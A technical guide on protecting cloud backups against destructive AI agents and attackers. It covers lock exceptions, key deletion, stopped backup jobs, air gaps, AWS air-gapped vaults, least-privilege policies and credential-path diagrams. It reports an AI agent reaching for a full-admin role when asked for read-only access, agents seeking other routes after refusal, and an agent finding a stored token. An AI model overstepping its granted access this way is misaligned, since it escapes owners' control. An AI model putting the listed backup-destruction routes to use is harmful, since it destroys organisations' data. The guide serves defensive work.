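This works, but an agent that can destroy keys can make the backups unreadable without touching the lock. AWS warns that Object Lock doesn't protect against the deletion of encryption keys. Google Cloud refuses to destroy a key in its own key service while that key still encrypts files under a locked policy. This protects the backup, but it also prevents anyone from erasing the data by destroying the key. An organisation that wants per-person keys has to manage them in its own software and back them up. If it puts that backup under a long lock, it can't erase a person's data by destroying their key until the lock expires.

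## How retention-locked backups can still be lost

Destroying the encryption key is one of several ways to lose a backup despite a retention lock. An administrator may still be able to remove the lock, or the lock may never have covered older backups. Even a lock that nobody can remove only blocks changes and deletions, so the cloud account can still be closed and new backups can still stop. Cloud providers document most of these exceptions, and the owner can prevent nearly all of them in advance.

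### Locks that an administrator can remove

A governance lock on an AWS backup vault, like one in S3, stops only users without a special permission. Someone with that permission can remove the lock from the whole vault with a single request. Removing it doesn't delete the backups, but AWS notes that users can then delete them.

An owner can easily mistake a governance lock for a compliance lock. AWS's description of a vault includes "Locked: true" in both modes. According to AWS, only a compliance lock has a lock date, so a script that checks only the "Locked" field would wrongly report a governance-locked vault as safe. The owner should keep at least one copy in compliance mode. If a company needs governance mode, it should deny the bypass and lock-removal permissions to every role an agent can use.

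An administrator can remove a vault's compliance lock until the lock's cooling-off period ends, and AWS accepts periods of up to 36,500 days, about a century. A typing error could therefore leave the lock removable for decades. The three-day minimum is enough for most owners, who should check the lock date after setting the period.

Azure and Google Cloud set no deadline for making a removable lock permanent. Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations* explains that an owner can turn on immutability while creating a vault but can lock the setting only afterwards. A company that creates its vaults from a template could easily forget this second step. Anyone with the Backup Contributor role could then turn immutability off, unless the company also requires approval from a security administrator.

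A file in Azure Blob Storage can also have a weaker lock than the files around it. According to Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, if a program sets a retention policy for a file during upload, that policy stays unlocked until somebody locks it, even if the default policy is already locked. Backup software should therefore upload files without their own policies so that they inherit the default.

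A regional outage can also undo a lock. If an owner locks a retention policy shortly before an unplanned switch to Azure's secondary region, the lock may not have reached that region. Microsoft advises owners to repeat any missing changes after the switch.

### Backups older than the lock

S3's default retention locks only files uploaded after it is turned on, according to AWS News Feed's *Applying Amazon S3 Object Lock at scale for petabytes of existing data* (2026), so an agent could still permanently delete every earlier backup. The owner can lock those backups too with S3 Batch Operations, a tool that applies one change to a long list of files.

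The other services treat older backups differently:

- **AWS backup vaults.** The lock blocks deletion of backups already in the vault but leaves their expiry dates alone. A backup with seven days of retention still expires after seven days, even if the lock requires 30 for new ones.
- **Google Cloud Storage.** A bucket's retention policy covers existing files, but Google Cloud counts from the day each file arrived. A one-year policy gives no protection to a backup that is already two years old.
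- **Azure Blob Storage.** A policy covers existing files except those that somebody has already deleted and that Azure is holding for possible recovery. Azure erases these for good when the recovery period ends.
- **Azure Backup.** Immutability on a vault doesn't cover operational backups, according to Microsoft. These are copies of disks and files that Azure keeps in the customer's own storage instead of in the vault.

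The easiest way to check whether a retention lock still protects old backups is to try to permanently delete one that nobody needs. If the deletion works, other backups of the same age are probably unprotected too.

### Backups that nobody can read

AWS encrypts backups with keys, some of which customers manage themselves. A customer can delete such a key only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), during which an authorised user can cancel the deletion. The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, and once AWS deletes it, the backups that depend on it are almost always permanently unreadable.

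Suppose an agent schedules the deletion of the hotel chain's backup key on 1 March and chooses the minimum waiting period of seven days. AWS may take up to a day longer, so the key is gone by 9 March. The backup made on 1 March stays under its 30-day lock until 31 March, and the chain pays to store it all month even though it can't read it.

An agent could delete a backup's encryption key by mistake. Companies delete unused keys to save money, but AWS keeps no list of what each key has encrypted, so the key to an old archive can look unused. If the nightly backups need the key, the next backup will probably fail and somebody will investigate. Deleting a key that protects only old backups causes no such failure until somebody tries to restore one.

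AWS can raise an alarm when a program tries to use a key that is awaiting deletion, but this misses keys that nobody uses. An alert on the deletion request itself covers both used and unused keys, and AWS records every such request in its activity log. Better still, the owner can use a key that AWS manages, which customers can't delete, or keep the key in a separate account, since AWS doesn't let anyone schedule a key's deletion from a different account.

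Someone can also make a locked backup of an AWS virtual server unusable by disabling its machine image, the template from which AWS would rebuild the server. Re-enabling the image makes the backup usable again. The owner can prevent the disruption by denying agents permission to disable images.

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes how a criminal group called Codefinger used stolen credentials to encrypt two victims' S3 data with a key that only the group held. Object Lock would have kept the readable versions from before the attack.

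### What survived Storm-0501

In August 2025, Microsoft described an attack that tested several of these protections at once. A criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 obtained the highest administrator role in one of a large company's Azure environments, then made itself the owner of every subscription there. An Azure subscription is roughly equivalent to an AWS account.

The group copied the company's data to its own servers and then began deleting storage accounts, snapshots and backups.

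| Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Resource locks, which block deletion of a cloud resource | The group removed several and deleted more data |
| Some of the immutability policies | The group removed these too |
| The remaining immutability policies | They held, and the group could not delete the data |
| Azure's recovery period for deleted keys, 90 days by default | The group encrypted the remaining data and deleted the key, but the company could still recover the key |

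Microsoft doesn't explain why only some of the immutability policies held. But nobody can delete a final policy in Azure, so the others were almost certainly not final. An administrator can switch off resource locks, just as they can switch off deletion protection on an Amazon database.

This was one attack, and Microsoft doesn't say how much data survived. Microsoft is also describing its own products, though it reports that some of the protections failed. Still, the outcome matches the documentation closely enough that a company using Azure should make its policies final. Microsoft also recommends purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently deleting a key before the recovery period ends.

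### Closed accounts and unpaid bills

A retention lock lasts only as long as the account that holds the backups. When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS keeps its contents for 90 days and then deletes them, including any backups in a locked vault, even if their locks have years left to run.

According to AWS, only the root user can close a standalone account, and only through the AWS website, so an agent that runs commands with an administrator role can't do it. But many companies group their accounts into an organisation, and the organisation's management account can close any of the others with a command. Moving the backups to a separate account in the same organisation therefore gives no protection against an agent with enough access to the management account.

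AWS limits an organisation to closing 10% of its member accounts in any 30 days. However, it always allows at least ten closures, so the limit won't protect a small company's only backup account.

A company has 90 days to ask AWS to reopen a closed account, but it must pay any outstanding balance in full within 30 days of the closure. AWS confirms the closure by email to the root user's address, so somebody should read that inbox. The best protection is to deny agents access to the root user and the management account.

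When someone locks a bucket's retention policy, Google Cloud automatically blocks deletion of the project that contains the bucket. A project owner can remove this block, though, so an agent shouldn't have the owner role.

A company can also lose its account by not paying its bill. AWS says it closes a suspended account if the customer doesn't pay the overdue balance within 30 days of the suspension, and the closure becomes permanent 60 days later. Microsoft's immutable storage gives no special protection against nonpayment, because the ordinary terms of the customer's contract apply.

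When a customer doesn't pay, some providers stop accepting new backups well before they delete the old ones. Under *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing* from the cloud storage company Wasabi, uploads stop on day 31, all access ends on day 61 and the account is due for deletion on day 90.

The usual cause of a failed payment is probably an expired bank card, but an agent could also run up a bill larger than the card's limit. A separate backup account is especially vulnerable because people rarely log in to it and may not see the payment reminders. Adding a second payment method and sending billing emails to more than one person both help.

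### When the backup job stops

An agent that can't delete backups may still be able to turn off the job that makes them. Azure's immutable vaults block changes that would shorten retention, but an administrator can still stop backing up a database or change the schedule. The existing backups then expire as planned. The same happens in a compliance-locked AWS vault if somebody redirects new backups elsewhere, according to AWS's *How do I migrate an Amazon RDS continuous backup recovery point*.

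Suppose the hotel chain backs up its bookings at 02:00 every night, and its backup service locks each recovery point for 30 days and then deletes it. At noon on day 0, when the chain has 30 recovery points, an agent that is tidying up scheduled tasks disables the backup job. One recovery point then expires each night and nothing replaces it, so the chain has 30 − *d* left at noon on day *d*, and none on day 30.

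| Noon on | Recovery points left | Work lost if the chain has to restore then |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 | 10 hours |
| Day 10 | 20 | Just over 10 days |
| Day 20 | 10 | Just over 20 days |
| Day 29 | 1 | Just over 29 days |
| Day 31 | 0 | Everything |

The last recovery point expires at 02:00 on day 30. The bookings system works normally throughout, so nobody has a reason to look at the backups. If an agent deletes the database on day 31, none of it can be recovered from the backup chain, even though every lock worked as configured.

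Backups in an ordinary S3 bucket would last longer, because S3 keeps a file after its lock ends until a person or an automatic clean-up rule deletes it. Most companies set up such a rule to control storage costs, and it would eventually delete the backups too.

An alert for failed backup jobs wouldn't catch a disabled job, which never runs and so never fails. The backup chain needs an alert on the age of its newest recovery point. AWS (2022) added a daily check of this age to AWS Backup Audit Manager, its tool for checking backups against a company's rules. A similar check, "Last recovery point was created", accepts age limits of 1 to 744 hours or 1 to 31 days, according to AWS's *Choosing your controls*.

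How soon a daily check raises an alert depends on the maximum age allowed for the newest recovery point. With a limit of 30 hours, that recovery point becomes too old at 08:00 on day 1, and the check detects this by 08:00 on day 2, when 28 recovery points remain. With a limit of 31 days, the check can't raise an alert until day 31, when no backups are left.

A different check could give false reassurance. AWS's *Controls and remediation* describes a control that checks every 24 hours whether a database or other resource has backups in a locked vault. On day 20 the chain still has ten backups, so it might well pass this check. The chain should also run the age alert from an account that the agent can't change, or the agent could disable the alert along with the backup job.

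Azure Backup also limits the damage by keeping the latest recovery point indefinitely if somebody stops the backups and chooses to keep the existing ones according to policy. Siva (2026), in *Need solution for backup cleanup*, complained about having to delete these recovery points by hand every month. With one such recovery point, the hotel chain would lose a month of bookings instead of all of them.

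S3's event holds can prevent the quiet expiry. The chain's nightly program could release the hold on the oldest backup only after storing a new one. If an agent stopped the program, the releases would stop too, and the chain would keep every backup still on hold. AWS lists maintaining a recovery window against ransomware as one use for event holds.

### Damaged data and self-hosted servers

A retention lock preserves whatever the backup job stored, even if the data was already damaged. If an agent empties a bookings table at noon, that night's backup contains an empty table. An alert that checks the age of the latest backup doesn't go off, because the backup is recent. If backups are kept for 30 days, every remaining backup contains the empty table after 30 nights.

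An alert on backup size would probably catch an empty table, because the new backup would be much smaller than the last, but it wouldn't catch a few hundred wrong prices. To recover from that kind of damage, the chain needs to keep backups longer than it takes somebody to notice.

When a company runs its own backup server, the server usually checks its own clock to decide whether a lock has ended. If the clock jumps forward a year, whether through tampering or a faulty time source, the server may treat every lock as expired and let its clean-up job delete the backups. The company should therefore use several independent time sources and choose software that rejects large jumps or warns about them.

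People who control the hardware can also destroy the backups without removing the lock. Somebody in the server room can take out the disks. Many servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator operate the server remotely even when its operating system isn't running. Anyone who can log in to the controller may be able to erase the disks, because only the operating system enforces the lock. If the backup server is a virtual machine, an administrator of the host computer can delete its virtual disk.

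It is safer to run the backup server on its own physical machine in a locked room. A company should also disconnect the machine's management controller from the network or put it on a network that agents can't reach.

### Who can use each exception

The table sorts the exceptions by the role each one requires. A production administrator runs the live systems, while a backup administrator controls backup schedules, retention and deletion. The account owner is the root user or whoever controls the organisation's management account. In a small company, an agent may hold both administrator roles.

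| Who can use it | Exception | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Production administrator | Damaging data before the backup job copies it | Longer retention, size alerts and test restorations |
| Production administrator, if the key is in the production account | Deleting the encryption key | A provider-managed key, or a key in a separate account |
| Production administrator | Disabling the machine image behind a server backup | Denying that permission |
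| Production administrator, if the same person runs the backup hardware | Changing the clock or erasing disks on a self-hosted server | Independent time sources, a separate physical machine and an isolated management controller |
| Backup administrator | Bypassing or removing a governance lock | Compliance mode, or denying the permissions |
| Backup administrator | Removing a vault lock during its cooling-off period | The three-day minimum, then a check of the lock date |
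| Backup administrator | Removing a policy that nobody has made final | Making the policy final |
| Backup administrator | Deleting backups older than the lock | Locking existing backups separately |
| Backup administrator | Stopping the backup job | An alert on the age of the newest recovery point, run from another account |
| Account owner | Closing the account, or deleting the Google Cloud project | Keeping agents away from the root user, the management account and the project owner role |
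| Only the provider | Deleting the contents of an account after unpaid bills | A second payment method and billing emails to several people |

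## Offline copies and air gaps

An agent can defeat a retention lock by closing a cloud account, deleting an encryption key or moving a server's clock forward, but it does each of these by sending a command to a connected computer, and a tape on a shelf can't receive commands. An air gap leaves no working connection between a backup and the systems it protects. *Air Gap* (Heckel, 2026) gives a strict definition, under which nothing on the backup storage can answer a network request while the storage is offline.

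### Writing, removing and rotating the copies

A small organisation can create an air gap with two external hard disks, and a larger one might use magnetic tapes. The routine is much the same:

1. Somebody connects a disk, or loads a tape into a drive.
2. The backup program writes the copy and reads it back to check it.
3. The person removes the disk or tape and labels it with the date and contents.
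4. They log where it is going and lock it away, ideally in another building.
5. At the next backup they use the other disk or tape, overwriting the older copy.

From step 1 until somebody removes the disk in step 3, an agent that controls the backup server can erase it as easily as any other disk. Pure Storage's *What Are Air Gaps and Are They Effective Data Security Strategies?* compares this temporary connection to a drawbridge that comes down only while data crosses.

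A disk that is connected for 12 hours a week is exposed for about 7% of the week, so an accidental deletion at a random moment would probably miss it. But an agent's deletion may not come at a random moment. An agent fixing a failed backup would be working while the disk was plugged in, and a hijacked agent could wait until the disk was connected.

Rotating two backup sets limits the damage. Suppose the hotel chain writes its bookings to disk A on Sunday 1 March, to disk B on 8 March and to disk A again on 15 March. If an agent erases the live database and disk A on 15 March, disk B still has the bookings from 8 March and the chain loses a week of work, whereas with only one disk it would lose all its bookings.

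The chain shouldn't connect disk B until it knows what erased disk A, because the same thing could erase disk B. Restoring data means connecting the last good copy, possibly while the agent is still running, so it is safer to read the disk on a machine that the agent can't reach. Tape cartridges usually have a small switch that stops a drive from writing to them, and somebody should set it before loading the tape.

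An air gap doesn't check the data that crosses it. Forrester's *Thinking Ransomware Defense* warns that malware can travel on the backup medium itself. An agent's mistakes can also be copied to an offline backup, just as they can to a locked one.

### Tapes and disks that only look offline

Large organisations often keep their tapes in a robotic library, a cabinet in which a mechanical arm moves tapes between storage slots and a drive. Tapes in the slots are not air-gapped, although they look offline, because the backup program can have the arm load any of them. An agent that controls the program can therefore have them all erased. The air gap exists only once somebody takes the tapes out of the library and stores them elsewhere. Commvault's *Data Isolation and Air Gapping* attributes tape's traditional role in air gaps to the fact that people can do this.

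An external disk is exposed to an agent as long as it stays plugged in. Even after a user ejects the disk on the screen, software can often mount it again. Some backup products connect to a networked disk or cloud store only during backups. This shortens the exposure, but an agent that controls the software can restore the connection at any time.

### How a power cut helped Maersk

The shipping company Maersk recovered from a cyberattack with the help of a server that was offline by accident. In 2017, the NotPetya malware got into its network through its Odessa office. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief the following year, says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that most of the damage happened within seven minutes. The damage included 49,000 laptops and both the main and backup systems for Active Directory, Microsoft's software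 for managing an organisation's users, computers and permissions.

Domain controllers are servers that each hold a copy of Active Directory and pass changes to one another. Maersk had these replicas but no offline backup of the directory. A 48-hour power cut in Lagos had shut down the domain controller there before the malware could reach it. Adam Banks, who led Maersk's response, describes in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* how a local administrator removed the server's hard drive and the company sent its jet to collect it. Maersk rebuilt the directory from the drive in nine days.

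Accounts differ on where the server was. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cites a journalist's reconstruction that puts it in Ghana, while Powell and Banks say Lagos. All three agree that it was disconnected.

They also disagree on how much the drive mattered. In Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell describes it as the only reason Maersk could recover. Banks says it saved up to four weeks. Banks's estimate is probably better, since he ran the recovery and Powell joined a year later. Banks also says the company's storage network escaped infection, so it still had backups of other data. But the index to those backups was on an infected server, which is a good reason to keep a printed copy of a tape log.

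The Lagos server was an ordinary replica that nobody had chosen as a backup, and if the power had come back during the attack, NotPetya would probably have destroyed it too. A deliberate air gap would have protected the directory just as well, and Maersk would have known where the copy was and how old it was.

Some of the immutability policies in the Storm-0501 attack held, so Powell went too far in concluding that there is "no such thing as online backup any more".

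### AWS's logically air-gapped vault

A company that runs entirely in the cloud may have no tape drive and nobody on site to swap disks. Cloud and backup companies sell these customers a logical air gap, which imitates physical separation with separate accounts and access rules.

AWS Backup's version of an air gap is the logically air-gapped vault. AWS stores the backups in an account that belongs to the AWS Backup service, according to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*. The vault in the customer's own account controls who can share the backups, restore them and approve a restoration.

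The vault is always locked in compliance mode, so no user can delete a backup before its retention period ends. AWS doesn't offer governance mode, presumably because the vault is meant to protect backups from a compromised administrator, who could lift a governance lock. The lock apparently has no cooling-off period, since the lock date in AWS's example matches the creation time to the millisecond. The owner has to set a minimum retention period of at least seven days and a maximum.

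By default, AWS also owns the encryption key, so an agent can't make the backups unreadable by deleting the key. A customer can supply a key instead, but AWS recommends keeping it in a separate organisation used only for recovery.

Another account can restore directly from the vault once the owner shares it. The owner enters the other account's number, and that account has 12 hours to accept the invitation. It can then view and restore the backups but not copy them. If an agent wrecks the hotel chain's production account, the chain can rebuild its bookings database in a clean account without moving the backups first.

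In May 2026, AWS published a reference approach to recovery from ransomware and other destructive events, which it updated in October as Panwar's *Cyber recovery on AWS*. The May version uses three kinds of account. Production accounts run the live systems, a recovery account owns the vault, and an isolated recovery environment has no network path to production or the internet. A company restores and checks its backups in the isolated environment before using them, so any malware they contain can't spread.

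Since November 2025, customers have also been able to send backups straight to the vault instead of copying them from an ordinary one (AWS, 2025). This saves storage but conflicts with the three-account design. According to AWS's *Primary backups to logically air-gapped vaults*, it works only if the vault is in the same account as the live data, so a company that wants the vault in a separate recovery account still has to copy backups there. AWS argues that the separate copy is unnecessary because the backups are already in accounts that AWS owns. The copy isn't needed to prevent deletion, but without it, an administrator of the production account would also control the vault's sharing settings.

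The direct route can also leave backups outside the air gap without an obvious error. If AWS can't put a backup in the air-gapped vault, it stores the backup in an ordinary vault and marks the job as completed, with a message giving the reason. This happens, for example, with databases encrypted with the key that AWS manages for RDS. The chain could see a successful job every night for a year and have nothing in the air-gapped vault. Somebody should check each job's record, which names the vault it used.

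Backups of some disks and databases pass through an ordinary vault on the way, and an administrator can delete the temporary copy there unless that vault is locked too. To copy a server's backup, AWS briefly shares it with an outside account, which looks suspicious in the activity log. AWS warns that the copy will fail if an automatic security tool cancels the sharing, and an agent handling security alerts could make the same mistake.

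### Recovery when the original account is lost

Sharing a vault requires somebody who can still log in to the account that owns it. Multi-party approval covers the case where nobody can, by letting a group of named people grant access from outside. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes the preparation:

1. The company creates a second AWS organisation for recovery, with its own logins.
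2. It names a team of approvers there and sets how many must agree. AWS re:Post gives two as the minimum.
3. It shares the team with the account that owns the vault and with a recovery account.
4. An administrator of the vault links it to the team.

If the company later loses the original account, someone in the recovery account requests access and AWS emails the approvers. Once enough of them agree, a "restore access" vault appears in the recovery account. It contains no data, but the company can use it to restore backups from the original vault. Deleting it doesn't affect the backups.

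Once the company has set up this route, an agent with administrator rights in the original account can't remove it alone, because unlinking the team also requires the team's approval. But the company must finish the setup before it needs the route. Invitations to approvers expire after 24 hours, and if one person declines, the team becomes inactive.

Multi-party approval still works after somebody closes the account that owns the vault, but only for 90 days. AWS stores approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, so an outage there could delay a recovery anywhere in the world.

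### Is a logical air gap an air gap?

Heckel's strict definition excludes the AWS vault because the vault accepts requests at all times. Forrester points out that backup tools also need a live network connection to send data to public cloud storage. FAST LTA (2026), the German storage company for which Heckel writes, dismisses the logical air gap as a marketing term. It argues that the passwords for an isolated backup network are usually on an administrator's computer or in a script, where an intruder can find them and delete the backups.

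FAST LTA sells physically separated storage, but its argument holds for a gap made only of firewalls and passwords. PocketOS's agent found its token in much the same way. The argument doesn't apply to a compliance lock, because no one can delete the backups, even with the owner's password.

Cohesity, which sells a "virtual air gap", accepts that the storage is electrically connected to the network. It considers the protection very strong because a user needs valid credentials and several proofs of identity to reach the data, which is also encrypted and immutable. A privileged agent may already have the credentials, so protection against it depends mainly on immutability. IBM's *What is an air gap?* says logical gaps are less secure than physical ones but easier to keep up to date. Scality, another storage company, says a logical gap works only while the two sides share nothing.

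Even AWS's three-account design falls short of Scality's standard, because production and the vault share a provider. They also share a backup job, which an agent in production may be able to stop. AWS says that not even AWS can alter or delete a locked vault that contains backups, but its software deletes those backups if the vault's account stays closed. AWS can therefore delete the data, and customers rely on its software to do so only when it should. Providers are unlikely to delete data by mistake, but Google's systems wrongly deleted UniSuper's private cloud in 2024.

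The name "air gap" is misleading for the AWS vault, which is more accurately a locked vault in someone else's account. It is good enough protection for most companies worried about an agent that has the company's credentials. A company that couldn't survive losing its data should also keep a copy that no cloud provider can delete.

### Comparing tape, disk and vault for 10 terabytes

The speeds and equipment prices here are assumptions. A tape drive runs at 300 megabytes a second, a disk at 200 and a cloud restoration at 500. A tape drive costs $5,000, each tape $100 and each disk $300. Fetching a tape or disk from another building takes four hours. The vault's price, $0.0575 per gigabyte a month, comes from AWS's example for Ireland.

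| | Two tapes, swapped weekly | Two disks, swapped weekly | Logically air-gapped vault, nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of newest copy | Up to about a week | Up to about a week | Up to about a day |
| Time to restore 10 TB | About 13 hours, including 4 to fetch the tape | About 18 hours, including 4 to fetch the disk | About 5.6 hours |
| Cost | $5,200 at the start, plus staff time | $600 at the start, plus staff time | $575 a month for one full copy, plus storage for each night's changes |
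| Could an agent with full cloud rights reach it? | No, unless the tape is in a drive or library that the agent also controls | No, unless the disk is plugged into a machine that the agent also controls | Yes. It could read the backups and stop new ones, but couldn't delete existing ones before their retention period ends |

The table's figures for tapes and disks assume that the live data is on the company's own premises. If the data is in AWS, the company has to download each full copy over the internet, which costs from about $0.09 a gigabyte according to N2W, which sells backup software for AWS. That is $900 for 10 terabytes, or about $3,900 a month for weekly copies, nearly seven times the price of the vault. Sending the data back over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take at least 22 hours, however fast the tape or disk is.

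For small databases, the cost of copying data out hardly matters. A company with 200 gigabytes in AWS would pay about $18 for each copy it downloaded to a disk, so it could easily afford a weekly offline copy as well as a nightly one in the vault.

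## Keeping backup administration out of an agent's reach

A locked vault or a disk in a drawer protects existing backups, but someone still has to control the schedule that makes new ones, the keys that encrypt them and the account that pays for them. The owner can keep these out of an agent's control by dividing the work among several credentials and checking that the agent can't get the dangerous ones.

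### What a production system needs

Backup work involves six separate powers, and a production system usually needs only the power to write.

| Power | What an agent could do with it | Does production need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a backup | Add useless backups, or overwrite good ones if the storage keeps no versions | Yes, if production sends its own backups |
| Read a backup | Leak everything in it | Only during a restoration |
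| Change schedules and retention | Stop new backups and let the old ones expire | No |
| Delete a backup | Destroy it, unless a lock prevents this | No |
| Manage the encryption key | Make every backup that uses the key unreadable | No, though it may need to encrypt with the key |
| Own the account | Close it | No |

The University of Pennsylvania advises its departments to use roles to control who can make backups and who can restore from them. Companies often combine both permissions in one role because it saves time during a disaster, but an owner can create a restoration role when needed.

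Amazon's S3 storage service makes this division fairly easy because its operations need specific permissions, which AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* lists. Suppose the hotel chain keeps its backups in a bucket in a separate backup account. It could put this policy on the bucket, where 111111111111 is the number of the production account:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
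  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ProductionMayAddBackups",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/backup-writer"},
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::hotel-backups/bookings/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ProductionMayNotDelete",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"],
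      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::hotel-backups/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalAccount": "111111111111"}
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The "Allow" statement lets one production role upload files to one folder. The chain must also give that role upload permission in the production account, since both accounts must allow the upload. AWS would reject deletions from production even without the "Deny" statement, because nothing allows them. The "Deny" statement is there in case somebody later gives production broader access to the bucket by mistake, since a "Deny" overrides any "Allow".

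The policy belongs on the bucket because an agent with administrator rights in production could edit a policy attached to a production role. The role also has no permission to set locks, so every upload gets the bucket's default retention period and the agent can't choose a shorter one.

Website owners have used credentials like this for years. In *Amazon S3 backup IAM policy*, a thread on the forum of Akeeba, which makes website backup software, a user describes giving each site a credential that could upload to its own folder but couldn't delete or download anything.

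Some backup products need broader permissions. Veeam's *Amazon S3 Storage Permissions* lists permissions to delete files and individual versions, presumably because the software removes expired backups itself. A company using such a product has to rely on a retention lock to prevent the software's credential from being used to destroy recent backups.

### When writing amounts to deleting

Permission to write can be enough to destroy a backup. In an S3 bucket without versioning, uploading a file replaces any existing file with the same name. If the backups are named by date, an agent can upload an empty file called bookings-2026-03-01, then another for 2 March, and so on, destroying a month of backups without having permission to delete them. On an ordinary file server, a program that can write to a file can usually empty it too.

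A locked bucket isn't vulnerable to this, because Object Lock requires versioning.

An agent that can write backups can also cause good backups to be deleted if the system keeps only a fixed number. Suppose a backup program keeps the latest 30. An agent empties the bookings table, then gets caught in a loop and runs the backup job 30 times in an hour. The program deletes the oldest backup after each run, so by the end of the hour all 30 contain an empty table. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* therefore recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of a fixed number.

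### Push and pull

In a push design, production sends its backups to the store and holds a credential for doing so. In a pull design, the backup system logs in to production and copies the data out, so production needs no credential for the store.

| | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent in control of production can destroy | The live data, and any backups that production's credential can delete or overwrite | The live data |
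| What an agent in control of the backup system can destroy | The backups | The backups, and any live data that the backup system's credential can change |

In both designs, an agent in production can damage the data before the next backup or prevent that backup from running.

A pull design is dangerous if the backup system can do more than read the servers it copies. Some backup programs run with administrator rights on every one of those servers, so an agent that controls the backup server can destroy both the originals and the backups. Such backup servers also store credentials, like those attackers took in the Mandiant case.

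A push design with a write-only credential and a locked bucket is probably the better choice for a small company, because there is no backup server to protect. A pull design suits an organisation that has people to look after the backup server and can keep agents off it.

With a managed service such as AWS Backup, who can control the service matters more than the direction of copying. The service copies the data itself, but an agent with permission to change the backup plan can stop the backups.

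### Separate accounts, logins and providers

A separate cloud account is the simplest form of separation. An agent with every permission in the production account has none in the backup account unless somebody grants them.

Separate accounts often share an identity provider, the service that checks employees' logins and confirms their identity to other systems. Anyone who administers it can usually reset passwords or give themselves access to more accounts. A backup account with its own logins avoids this. AWS recommends a separate recovery organisation with an independent identity provider for companies that want to be able to recover from losing their whole AWS organisation.

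Keeping backups with a second cloud provider also protects against mistakes by the first, such as Google's deletion of UniSuper's private cloud. This option takes the most work because staff have to learn and maintain two systems.

*Protecting Backup and Recovery in the Age of Ransomware* (Owens, 2025) recommends independent identities for backup systems and independent management of the machines they run on. Owens considers immutable storage the most effective protection, and isolation especially important where immutability isn't available. That order of priority seems right for AI agents too, because immutable storage still protects the backups if the separation fails.

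Separation fails when something connects the two sides, such as single sign-on, which lets employees reach many systems with one login. If two different cloud providers trust the same identity provider, the identity provider's administrator can delete data in both.

In AWS, the organisation's management account is another connection. When a company creates an account through AWS Organizations, AWS by default adds a role that lets administrators of the management account take full control of the new one. Few people remember this role, because they didn't create it.

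A deployment pipeline is a program that updates servers whenever someone changes the code that describes them. If the pipeline has a role in the backup account, anyone who can change that code can make the pipeline delete backups. A coding agent can normally do this unless someone else has to approve its changes.

An agent that can read a password store can gain access to every system whose passwords are in it. A team may give the backup account a long, unique password but then save it in the same shared folder as the production passwords.

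The connection people most easily overlook is an administrator's laptop with an agent running on it. Zhong and colleagues found that harm went beyond the project folder in 42% of the reports where they knew how far it reached. The laptop may hold cloud keys, an unlocked password manager and a browser logged in to the backup account. A second login factor doesn't help once the administrator has logged in, because the browser stores proof of the completed login.

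Providers can reduce the credentials an agent finds on disk. The PocketOS agent found a token there. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's newer connection for AI tools leaves no token on disk and uses short-lived tokens for the workspaces and projects the user selects.

### Drawing the paths to the last copy

An owner can find these connections by drawing a diagram. Each credential, login or machine is a node. An arrow runs from A to B if somebody who controls A can obtain B or act as B. The owner then does the following:

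1. List every copy of the data. Beside each, write down every identity that can destroy it, including those that can delete its encryption key or close its account.
2. Mark the agent's node.
3. For each node, ask who can read its password, reset it, use its role or change the code it runs. Draw an arrow for each answer.
4. Starting at the agent, mark every node that an arrow leads to, then every node that an arrow leads to from there, and continue until nothing new appears.
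5. Check each copy. If at least one has no marked identity beside it, the backups pass.

Let *R* be the set of marked nodes and *D*(*c*) the set of identities that can destroy copy *c*. The backups pass if at least one copy *c* has no member of *D*(*c*) in *R*. An action that needs two people's approval counts as reachable only if the agent can reach both of their logins.

The test covers indirect routes because agents take them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user refuses a request. Agents can also create new routes by granting access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check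 stopped it. If an agent has permission to grant roles, the owner should draw arrows on the diagram to every role it could grant.

Large organisations do this kind of analysis with software such as BloodHound, which maps these paths through Microsoft directories. A small firm can do it on one sheet of paper.

### A firm with three accounts

Suppose a six-person firm sells appointment software to dentists. It has three AWS accounts: one for production, one for backups, and a company account that pays the bills and manages the other two. Every night, a job in production uses a write-only role to copy the database to a versioned bucket in the backup account. The bucket has no retention lock.

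Only the firm's owner has an administrator login for the company and backup accounts. The developer has administrator rights in production and runs a coding agent on a laptop, so the agent can delete the live database and its automated backups, but the nightly copies look safe.

The firm draws these arrows:

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Developer's laptop | The agent runs as the developer |
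| Developer's laptop | Production administrator | The laptop has a saved AWS login |
| Production administrator | Write-only backup role | An administrator can use any role in the account |
| Developer's laptop | Shared password manager | The developer leaves it unlocked during the day |
| Shared password manager | Root user of the backup account | It stores the password and generates the login codes |
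| Developer's laptop | Code repository | The laptop has a saved key |
| Code repository | Deployment pipeline | The pipeline runs whatever the repository tells it to |
| Deployment pipeline | Company account administrator | The owner used the pipeline to set up the accounts and never removed its role |
| Company account administrator | Backup account administrator | AWS created a role for this |

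Two paths lead from the agent to the nightly copies:

- agent → laptop → password manager → root user of the backup account
- agent → laptop → code repository → pipeline → company account → backup account

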